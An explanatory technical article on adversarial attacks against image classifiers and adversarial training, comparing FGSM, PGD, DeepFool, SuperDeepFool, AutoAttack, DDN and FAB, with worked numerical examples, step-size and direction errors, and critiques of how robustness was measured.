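# Inaccurate gradient steps in adversarial training, and the adaptive step sizes proposed to correct them

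## Adversarial perturbations, gradient steps and adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a neural network, most often an image classifier, on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the network err. It is one of the leading defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unchanged to a person but that a classifier mislabels. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation and is usually tiny. In much of the research on small colour photographs, no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its full range.

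Each training image needs a new perturbation every time it is used, because the network has changed since the last time. Computing the best perturbation of a deep network exactly would take too long, so training methods estimate it from the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. An attack (any procedure for finding an adversarial perturbation) moves the image along this gradient in one or more steps, and the distance moved in each step is the step size. If the step size is wrong, or if the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss further out, the network trains on perturbations that are weaker than they should be. The trained network can then be far less robust than it appeared to be during training.

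### Two problems that are easy to confuse

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network assign a label they chose. With changes too faint to see, they made the image classifier AlexNet label a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Random noise is much less effective. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable to a person still left about half of them correctly labelled, while adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation left none.

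Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, stated the same problem for any change of label:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

Here x is the image, k(x) is the label the classifier gives it, and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation r. The solution is the minimal perturbation, and its length is the image's margin.

The other problem fixes the size beforehand. Given a budget ε, the task is to find the perturbation δ within that budget that raises the loss L the most:

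max L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack algorithms, sorts attacks into minimum-norm and fixed-budget families along this line.

The minimal perturbation and the fixed-budget perturbation can be very different. If an image has a margin of 2/255 and the budget is 8/255, the minimal perturbation stops just across the decision boundary, where the classifier is close to undecided. The fixed-budget perturbation maximizes the loss within the budget, and the classifier may be confidently wrong at that point. If the margin is 12/255 instead, the minimal perturbation exceeds the budget. The fixed-budget problem still has a solution, but it doesn't change the predicted label.

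Knowing the margins of all test images gives the classifier's accuracy at any budget, an advantage that *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) claims for minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack only determines whether a margin lies below one chosen ε, but it is much easier to run. The minimum-norm problem requires the label to change, and gradient descent cannot handle this condition directly because it is not differentiable. Szegedy's group had to replace it with a penalty term and search over the penalty's weight. Adversarial training usually uses the fixed-budget problem.

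This matters for judging the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the best-known single-step attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors object that FGSM only coarsely approximates the optimal perturbation, by which they mean the minimal one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce minimal perturbations. How well it solves the fixed-budget problem is a separate question, and the relevant one for training.

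### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, and E for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. A small inner maximum for an image guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can do much harm to it, whatever algorithm an attacker uses.

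The guarantee holds only for the true maximum of the loss. A real attack finds a perturbation whose loss is at or below that maximum, so training lowers an underestimate of it. The formula does not ensure that this underestimate stays close to the maximum once the network starts to adapt to the attack.

There is also a theoretical gap. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the gradient taken at the inner maximiser is a valid direction for improving the weights. It assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, but neither condition holds for deep networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

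### FGSM and its repetition

FGSM comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who argued that networks behave almost linearly around an input. Suppose that they do. With g for the gradient of the loss at x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel value contributes its own term, and the budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε. The terms can therefore be maximised one at a time. The largest value that gᵢδᵢ can take is ε|gᵢ|, and it takes that value when δᵢ is ε with the sign of gᵢ. Putting the coordinates together gives

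δ = ε · sign(g)

which raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. So FGSM is the exact solution of the inner maximisation, provided that the loss is linear across the whole budget. The formula also accounts for the power of tiny changes. The budget for each pixel value stays the same as images grow, but the sum has more terms.

FGSM involves no approximation for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits that FGSM had altered with a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also trained a deeper network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses. Its error rate on FGSM examples was 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without this training. The gain was large, but it was measured with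 the same attack used in training.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step on a smaller scale. From the current perturbation it computes a new gradient, moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign, and clips whatever has left the budget back to its edge:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

PGD usually starts from a random point inside the perturbation budget, and PGD-k takes k gradient steps. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry's group trained with seven steps of size 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255.

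Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) show in *Adapting Step-size* that a sign step is projected gradient ascent in which every coordinate has its own step size, inversely proportional to the size of its gradient. A pixel value that hardly affects the loss therefore moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This is optimal in the linear case, but they note that in other cases the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply, even for convex functions.

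Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The group took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find much higher maxima, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist.

Multi-step attacks are more accurate than single-step ones but slower. Each attack step needs one gradient computation in addition to the one that updates the weights, so single-step training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and PGD-7 takes about eight times as much. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) describe FGSM as a relatively inaccurate approximation of the inner maximisation, but they tried to make training with it work because it saves so much computation.

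### Errors of length and errors of direction

Real loss functions are curved, so a single gradient step can fail in two ways. It may go too far or not far enough along its direction, or another direction within the perturbation budget may lead to a higher loss, in which case no step size would reach the maximum.

A constructed example with two pixel values makes the difference concrete. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to them, each limited to 1 in size, and let the change in loss be

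gain = d₁ + 0.2·d₂ − 1.5·d₁²

At the starting point the gradient is (1, 0.2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a loss increase of 1.2, but the actual change is 1 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. An input whose loss falls under attack is called an abnormal adversarial example.

If the direction stays fixed and only the length varies, the gain at the point (t, t) is 1.2t − 1.5t², which peaks at 0.24 when t = 0.4. The true optimum can be found by treating the coordinates separately. The terms in d₁ peak at d₁ = 1/3, while the term in d₂ increases up to the limit of d₂ = 1, so the optimum is (1/3, 1), with a gain of about 0.367.

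| Attack | End point | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, full step | (1, 1) | −0.3 |
| Best step in the same direction | (0.4, 0.4) | +0.24 |
| Five sign steps of 0.25, with clipping | (0.25, 1) | +0.356 |
| True optimum | (1/3, 1) | +0.367 |

FGSM falls 0.667 short of the optimum. A better step size recovers 0.54 of that, about four fifths. The rest is an error of direction, because the first pixel value should move by a third and the second by the full amount, and a single step size cannot move them by different amounts. Following the raw gradient instead of its sign does not help here, since it gains only 0.18 even at its best length. Repeating the sign step, as PGD does, helps because the gradient's sign in the first coordinate flips once that coordinate overshoots, while the second coordinate keeps increasing. With steps of 0.25, the first coordinate keeps alternating between 0.25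 and 0.5 and never settles on 1/3, so PGD also has a step-size problem, though a milder one.

The four-fifths figure depends on the numbers chosen for this example. Replacing the last term with −d₁·d₂ makes the two pixel values interact but leaves the gradient at the start unchanged. FGSM then gains 0.2, the best step in its direction gains 0.36, and the true optimum at (1, −1) gains 1.8, so the right step size removes a tenth of the error.

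Both errors have counterparts in real networks. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of length in a network that had lost its robustness during FGSM training at 8/255. FGSM steps of 2/255 sharply reduced the network's accuracy, but at 6/255 its accuracy was unexpectedly high, so the longer step was the weaker attack. An older control experiment by Goodfellow's group shows the importance of direction. They trained a network on digits in which every pixel value had moved by the full budget, up or down at random. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, hardly better than one with no such training, so full-size perturbations in random directions gave almost no protection.

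How much this matters depends on the size of the perturbation budget. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same perturbation, and Mądry's group considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train with in that case. With a large budget, the group found that networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no robustness to PGD. The abrupt form of this failure is now called catastrophic overfitting.

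### Measuring robustness

Researchers compare defences by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. A successful perturbation proves that an image is vulnerable, but an image that withstands one attack may still be misclassified under a better one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

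The two-pixel example shows how loose FGSM's estimate of robustness can be. Suppose the classifier errs as soon as the loss has risen by 0.2. FGSM at full budget lowers the loss, so the label stays correct and the image counts as robust. But moving both pixel values by 0.24 is enough to cause an error, so the image's margin is less than a quarter of the budget.

On a real network the gaps are smaller but still matter. Mądry's group attacked one CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The model was the same throughout, so the 10.3-point difference between FGSM and PGD-20 comes from the attacks.

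PGD can also overestimate a model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces its failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, below the value that an adaptive scheme reaches. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss but 40.22% under a set of more varied attacks.

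That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks and which needs no tuning by hand:

- Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it whenever fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stalled. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that does not change when a network scales up its outputs.
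- FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so AutoAttack draws on both of the problems described above.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that work.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

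Even accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack result. An attack's performance also depends on its implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored implementations by how close they came to the best result that any tested attack achieved across a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

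## DeepFool's case against the fast gradient sign method

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, and made an early argument that adversarial training needs a more accurate attack than FGSM. They claimed that FGSM perturbs images far more than necessary, that training on its images can make a network less robust, and that testing with FGSM can hide this loss of robustness. Their networks were small and AutoAttack did not exist yet, so their numbers are not a guide to current defences. The algorithm remains more relevant than those numbers. It computes the size of each step from the image and the network, whereas FGSM uses one size for all images.

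### The algorithm

Take a classifier with two classes that computes a single number, f(x) = w·x + b, and chooses the class by the sign of that number. Such a function is called affine. Its decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. The shortest way to the boundary runs at right angles to it, along w, so the minimal perturbation has a closed formula:

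r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The perturbation r has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. For example, let f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and start at the point (1, 1), where f = 5. Here w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖₂² = 25, so r = −(5/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). This perturbation has length 1 and leads to (0.4, 0.2), where f = 0.

The answer changes if the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any coordinate. Every coordinate may then move by the same amount at no extra cost, and the best perturbation is

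r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w. In the example this sum is 7, so each coordinate moves by −5/7, or about −0.714. The Euclidean solution needs a change of 0.8 in the second coordinate and is therefore slightly worse by this measure.

A deep network is not affine, so DeepFool repeats the projection. It replaces f by its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, computes a new gradient there and continues until the label changes:

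xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − (f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²) · ∇f(xᵢ)

For a function of one variable, this is Newton's method for finding a root. For f(x) = x² − 2 and a start at 3, the iterates are 1.833, 1.462 and 1.415, which approach the root at 1.414 without crossing it. The iterates can also approach a classifier's decision boundary without crossing it, so the algorithm multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image over. It usually needed fewer than three iterations on the networks tested.

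Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the two-class version is also gradient descent with a step size that the algorithm sets automatically. The step size is the factor in front of the gradient, f / ‖∇f‖₂², which equals 0.2 in the example. It grows with the remaining distance and shrinks where the function is steep. Later methods for adapting the step size in adversarial training use other rules, but they are based on the same idea that one fixed length cannot suit every image.

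With more than two classes, the network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. DeepFool estimates the distance to every rival class separately, dividing the gap between the two scores by the length of the gradient of that gap, and steps towards the nearest rival. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest score. For example, a rival that trails by 2 points, where the gap has a gradient of length 1, is at an estimated distance of 2, while a rival that trails by 3 points, with a gradient of length 3, is at a distance of only 1. This method requires computing one gradient for every class considered. It is also greedy, taking the best step for the current approximation regardless of later steps, and its inventors acknowledge that it may miss the minimal perturbation.

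On an affine classifier with two classes, the maximum-norm version of DeepFool moves in the same direction as FGSM, and only the length of the step differs. In the example, FGSM with a budget of 0.5 leaves f at 1.5 and fails, while a budget of 1 takes f to −2, well past the boundary. On a deep network with several classes, the directions also differ. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the directions towards all rival classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and FGSM computes it only once.

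### How much longer FGSM's perturbations were

The DeepFool paper measured robustness by dividing the size of each perturbation by the size of the image and averaging over the test images. It tested networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet. The networks included LeNet, a small convolutional network, and NIN (Network in Network), which is somewhat deeper.

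| Network | Euclidean: DeepFool | Euclidean: FGSM | Maximum norm: DeepFool | Maximum norm: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – |

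FGSM's perturbations were roughly 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's, measured by Euclidean length, on the four smaller networks, and 13 to 25 times as long on ImageNet. For LeNet on MNIST, they were on average as long as the image. DeepFool was slower than FGSM, taking 1.1 seconds per image for NIN on a laptop, compared with 0.18 seconds. The penalty method of Szegedy's group took over 50 seconds and found slightly longer perturbations than DeepFool.

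The Euclidean comparison disadvantages FGSM, which changes every pixel value by the full budget and so produces the longest perturbation possible for that budget. In the maximum norm, for which FGSM was designed, its perturbations were only 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's.

This ratio is smaller partly because the group applied one FGSM budget to all the images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so FGSM perturbed most images more than necessary. DeepFool found a separate length for each image. The table therefore compares roughly the 90th percentile of the lengths FGSM needed with the average of DeepFool's lengths.

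The size of this effect depends on how the lengths are distributed. Suppose FGSM's smallest successful step had equalled the true margin of every image. If the margins were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the 90th percentile would be 1.8 times the average. If they followed an exponential distribution, with many small margins and a few large ones, the factor would be 2.3. The real distribution is unknown, but a shared budget could produce much of the measured gap without any error in FGSM's direction. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, summarised the result as smaller perturbations at similar fooling ratios, without mentioning the shared budget.

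Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) made a fairer comparison in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* by searching for FGSM's smallest successful step on each image separately. They reported median squared distances, whose square roots give lengths. FGSM's perturbations were still 3.1 times as long as DeepFool's on MNIST, 2.1 times on CIFAR-10 and between 2.3 and 4.3 times on three ImageNet networks. Since each image had its own step length, the remaining gap must come from FGSM's direction.

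It is harder to tell how much of that is a real failure of FGSM. Brendel and colleagues measured Euclidean length, which puts a sign step at a disadvantage. But their written formula uses the gradient itself, not its sign, so it is uncertain exactly which attack produced the numbers.

### DeepFool's own errors

The same comparison shows that DeepFool does not always find the minimal perturbation either. On MNIST, a slower attack by Carlini and Wagner found perturbations about 30% shorter, although DeepFool did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

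DeepFool's lead author and two colleagues later examined its errors in *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023). A minimal perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle, but DeepFool's perturbations often do neither. When they gradually shrank its perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network, most images stayed misclassified until the length had fallen to about 90% of the original. They conclude that DeepFool "typically finds an overly perturbed point", the same criticism that the original DeepFool paper made of FGSM.

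The angle between the perturbation and the boundary was worse. If a perturbation is at a right angle to the boundary, the cosine between it and the gradient at its end point is 1. The average cosine was 0.89 for a LeNet but 0.14 for ResNet-18, a deeper network.

A constructed example shows how an attack can reach the boundary exactly and still take a poor direction. Let r₁ and r₂ be the changes to two pixel values, and let

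f = 1 − r₁·(1 + r₂)

At the start f = 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0). DeepFool moves to (1, 0), where f = 0, reaching the boundary in one step with a perturbation of length 1. A shorter perturbation in the same direction would not reach the boundary. But the nearest boundary point is about (0.72, 0.38), at a distance of 0.82. DeepFool misses it because r₂ affects f only once r₁ has changed, so the first gradient has no r₂ component.

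SuperDeepFool adds a correction after DeepFool reaches the boundary. It projects the whole perturbation onto the direction of the gradient at that point, then returns to the boundary with ordinary DeepFool steps. In the example, the gradient at (1, 0) is (−1, −1), and the projection gives (0.5, 0.5). One more DeepFool step leads to (0.65, 0.55), at a distance of 0.85, and a second round reduces the distance to 0.82.

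On real networks, correcting the length of DeepFool's perturbation shows how much of its error comes from length and how much from direction. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a perturbation length of 0.19 for DeepFool. Searching along the same direction for the exact boundary lowers this to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool with the same search reaches 0.09. The search therefore removes 0.03 of DeepFool's 0.10 excess over SuperDeepFool, and most of the remaining excess comes from direction. On three adversarially trained networks, the search removed between 40% and 72% of the excess.

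These shares are approximate. SuperDeepFool's result may be longer than the true minimum, in which case the share due to length is smaller. DeepFool's reported lengths also vary, and the main comparison gives 0.26 for the same type of network. Still, the shares show that an automatic step size can leave a large error in direction.

### The fine-tuning test

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested whether DeepFool's shorter perturbations made better training data. They trained copies of their four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) at half the previous learning rate. One copy of each network trained only on images perturbed by DeepFool, another only on images perturbed by FGSM, and a third only on clean images.

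Training on DeepFool's images made the networks more robust, with a clear gain after one epoch. Robustness, measured as the average size of the perturbation needed to fool the network, rose by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for NIN. Training on FGSM's images could lower robustness, which surprised the researchers.

Test error on clean images followed the same pattern:

| Network | After clean images | After DeepFool images | After FGSM images |
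|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Training on FGSM images nearly doubled NIN's error and more than quadrupled LeNet's error on MNIST. The improvements with DeepFool are small by comparison, except for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and are reported without error bars.

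The DeepFool researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations did harm because they were too large. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three and fine-tuned a network on the results. The larger perturbations made the fine-tuned network less robust. For MNIST, they explained that a large enough perturbation can change the digit itself. They show a handwritten 1 that looks more and more like a 7 as the perturbation grows, so a network trained to call it a 1 is learning a wrong label.

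This is good evidence that overly long perturbations can do harm, but it does not show that length was the whole problem with FGSM, because the stretched perturbations kept DeepFool's direction. To test FGSM's direction, the group would have had to shorten each FGSM perturbation until it only just fooled the network and then train on those images, but they report no such experiment. If that training had worked as well as training with DeepFool, a better step size would have been enough to fix FGSM.

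The design also differs from the usual form of adversarial training. Each network trained on the same data in all five epochs, which suggests that the group computed the perturbations once, against the original network. A network can learn to withstand a fixed set of perturbed images while remaining vulnerable to new perturbations, and FGSM's large sign patterns may be especially easy to learn. The FGSM copies also saw no clean images. Goodfellow's group had trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses from the start, and the test error of their MNIST network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mention this result and attribute the disagreement to the different set-up. Their experiment therefore shows harm only from this form of FGSM training.

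### Testing a network with the attack that trained it

Another weakness of the 50% and 40% gains is that the group measured them with DeepFool, the same attack that had produced the training images. They chose it as the most accurate attack available, but the length it returns is only an upper bound on the true value, as is robust accuracy under a given attack. If fine-tuning made the network harder for DeepFool to linearise, DeepFool would return longer perturbations even though the true margins had not changed.

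The group knew of this danger with FGSM. They also fine-tuned NIN on FGSM images, with the learning rate cut by 90%, and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the benefit of the training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first epoch, which DeepFool detected. The group did not use a third attack to run the same check on networks trained on DeepFool's images.

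Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) ran this kind of check on a different attack in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They criticised research on fast attacks, in which they included DeepFool, for measuring robustness with the same algorithm that had generated the training examples. Their own measurement relies on many networks being piecewise linear. Each image lies in a region where the network is exactly affine, and linear programming can find the smallest perturbation within that region that gives the image the network's second-choice label.

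They fine-tuned a LeNet for MNIST on examples from the method of Szegedy's group and counted how many test images had an adversarial example within 20/255. Measured with that same method, the share fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%. Measured with linear programming, it fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%, so most of the apparent gain was confined to the attack used in training. When they fine-tuned on examples from linear programming instead, the share fell under both measurements, to 1.12% and 5.03%.

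The success on MNIST did not carry over to the harder CIFAR-10 dataset, where fine-tuning a NIN network on the linear-programming examples reduced the share of vulnerable images only from 61.5% to 59.6%. Bastani and colleagues did not test DeepFool, and its 40% gain for NIN is a different kind of measurement, so their results do not refute that gain. They are still a reason to check it with an independent attack before accepting it.

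An experiment by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gives direct evidence that DeepFool can mislead a comparison of two networks. They trained one ResNet-18 with pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values inside the network, and one without. When measured with DeepFool, the median perturbation more than doubled with pooling, from 0.40 to 0.90. With SuperDeepFool, the increase was from 0.16 to 0.21, and four other attacks also gave far smaller increases than DeepFool did. DeepFool's inventors were right that an inaccurate attack can lead to false conclusions about robustness, but DeepFool can lead to them too.

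### When a large perturbation is a fault

A minimum-norm attack estimates the margin, so an image is "overly perturbed" if the attack moves it any distance past the boundary, which makes the estimate too large. FGSM with one budget for all images is poorly suited to estimating the margin.

Training at a fixed budget instead requires the perturbation with the highest loss within that budget, and one that stops at the boundary is too weak. For the earlier image with a margin of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, training on the minimal perturbation may move the boundary out to 3/255, but larger perturbations within the budget can still fool the network. Only a new perturbation, computed against the changed network, can push the boundary further. Some later methods trained on minimal perturbations that they recomputed as the network changed, and others used a single DeepFool step as the training attack.

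The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that size alone did not make the FGSM copies bad for training. In the maximum norm, FGSM's perturbations for NIN averaged 0.024 of the image's largest pixel value, against 0.008 for DeepFool. Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255, or 0.031, which is larger than the perturbations that DeepFool's inventors considered excessive. Their network still reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. The comparison is rough because the networks and units differ, but it shows that training can succeed with perturbations about four times as large as the minimal ones for an ordinary network. Mądry's group recomputed their perturbations at every training step, using several gradient steps for each.

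The two aims also need different measures of success. The DeepFool paper reports an average margin, relative to the size of the image, while robust accuracy is the appropriate measure for a fixed budget. Suppose four images have margins of 1, 1, 1 and 13. The average is 4, but an attack with a budget of 2 fails on only one image. If all four margins are 3, the average is lower, but the attack fails on all four images. A 40% higher average could therefore come with a large gain in robust accuracy or almost none.

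A large perturbation can still be a fault in fixed-budget training in two cases. In the first, the budget is so large that a 1 turns into a 7, making the training label wrong. This calls for a smaller budget rather than a more accurate attack. In the second, the step overshoots the peak of the loss, as in the earlier two-pixel example, where FGSM's full step made the image easier to classify. Detecting this error requires comparing the loss at the end of the step with the loss at other points within the budget, because the size of the minimal perturbation does not reveal it.

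Bastani and colleagues mention in passing a case where FGSM missed such points. With a budget of 20/255, it found one adversarial example among the 10,000 MNIST test images, although linear programming had shown that 7.15% of them were vulnerable within that budget. The examples found by linear programming all lay in the region where the network is affine, so curvature does not explain why FGSM missed them. FGSM's full-size step may have moved the images out of that region, to places where the first gradient no longer applied. The result concerns one small network with ordinary training, but it shows FGSM failing at the fixed-budget problem itself, which DeepFool's measurements of minimal perturbations could not show.

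## Training on examples at the decision boundary

Several later training methods attack each image only about as far as its own margin, which they re-estimate throughout training. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that this is better than using one budget for all images. They show a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird that becomes a deer when each pixel value changes by at most 8/255. A network that labels everything within this budget "bird" must misclassify some real deer. Other images keep their class under much larger changes, so their budget could be larger than 8/255.

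The experiments use two norms, the largest change to any single value and the Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74. A perturbation of length 0.5 can change 25 values by 0.1 each, which is more than three times 8/255. A network can therefore resist one kind of perturbation and fail against the other, so results for the two norms are not interchangeable.

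### Separating length from direction

Training at the boundary needs a fast estimate of the margin. The penalty method of Szegedy's group and its successor by Carlini and Wagner are slow because they have to find a suitable penalty weight for every image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best weight on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵. Their own attack, DDN, has no penalty. It stores the perturbation's Euclidean length ε separately from its direction and repeats three operations:

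1. Scale the gradient g of the loss to a chosen length α and add it to the perturbation: δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖₂.
2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image already fools the network, and by 1.05 if it does not.
3. Rescale δ to length ε and clip the pixel values to their valid range.

In DDN, the gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation, whose length grows or shrinks depending on the predicted label. Once the direction settles, the length alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so it also slowly shrinks, which makes the search finer. DDN returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the network.

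On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of DDN produced a mean perturbation length of 0.150. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.154 after about 36,000 gradient computations per image, and DeepFool reached 0.180 after 25. For 1,000 images, DDN took 4.7 seconds and Carlini and Wagner's attack took half an hour.

This made DDN fast enough for training, although 100 gradient computations per image is still far more than PGD-7 needs. To save time, Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images for 200 epochs and then on DDN's images for 30 more, with perturbations capped at a Euclidean length of 1. They compared it with the network from Mądry's group, using the shortest perturbation that DDN, DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack could find for each image. The DDN-trained network did better on every measure:

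- Clean accuracy was 89.0%, against 87.3% for Mądry's network.
- Robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 was 67.6%, against 56.1%.
- At a budget of 1.0 it was 39.9%, against 24.4%.

On MNIST, with a cap of 2.4, clean accuracy was 99.01% compared with 98.53%, and robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 1.5 was 87.2% compared with 67.3%.

This comparison is not a fair test of stopping at the boundary, because Mądry's group trained its networks against maximum-norm perturbations, while Rony's group trained and tested in the Euclidean norm. PGD training with a fixed Euclidean budget would have been a fairer control. The cap on perturbation length also makes the method partly a fixed-budget one. About 40% of test images withstood perturbations of length 1, and for images like these, training uses a perturbation that stops at the cap before reaching the boundary.

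### Correcting the direction

DeepFool needs fewer gradients than DDN, but the boundary point it reaches may not be the nearest one. In the earlier example f = 1 − r₁·(1 + r₂), it stops at (1, 0), at a distance of 1, although the nearest boundary point is 0.82 away. FAB and SuperDeepFool keep DeepFool's linear approximation but add a correction that moves the perturbed image back towards the original.

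FAB is the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, observed that DeepFool looks for the boundary but has no incentive to stay close to the original image. FAB approximates the boundary at the current point by a flat plane, as DeepFool does, but projects both the current point and the original image onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original image's projection is

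a = d / (d + d₀), up to a fixed maximum

where d is the current point's distance from the plane and d₀ is the original image's distance. Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues from there.

In the example, moving back from (1, 0) gives (0.9, 0), where the approximate boundary is r₁ + 0.9·r₂ = 1. DeepFool's projection would lead to (0.955, 0.050), at a distance of 0.956. FAB gives the original image's projection, (0.552, 0.497), a weight of 0.09, so it moves to (0.919, 0.090), at a distance of 0.923. One round removes about two fifths of DeepFool's excess length.

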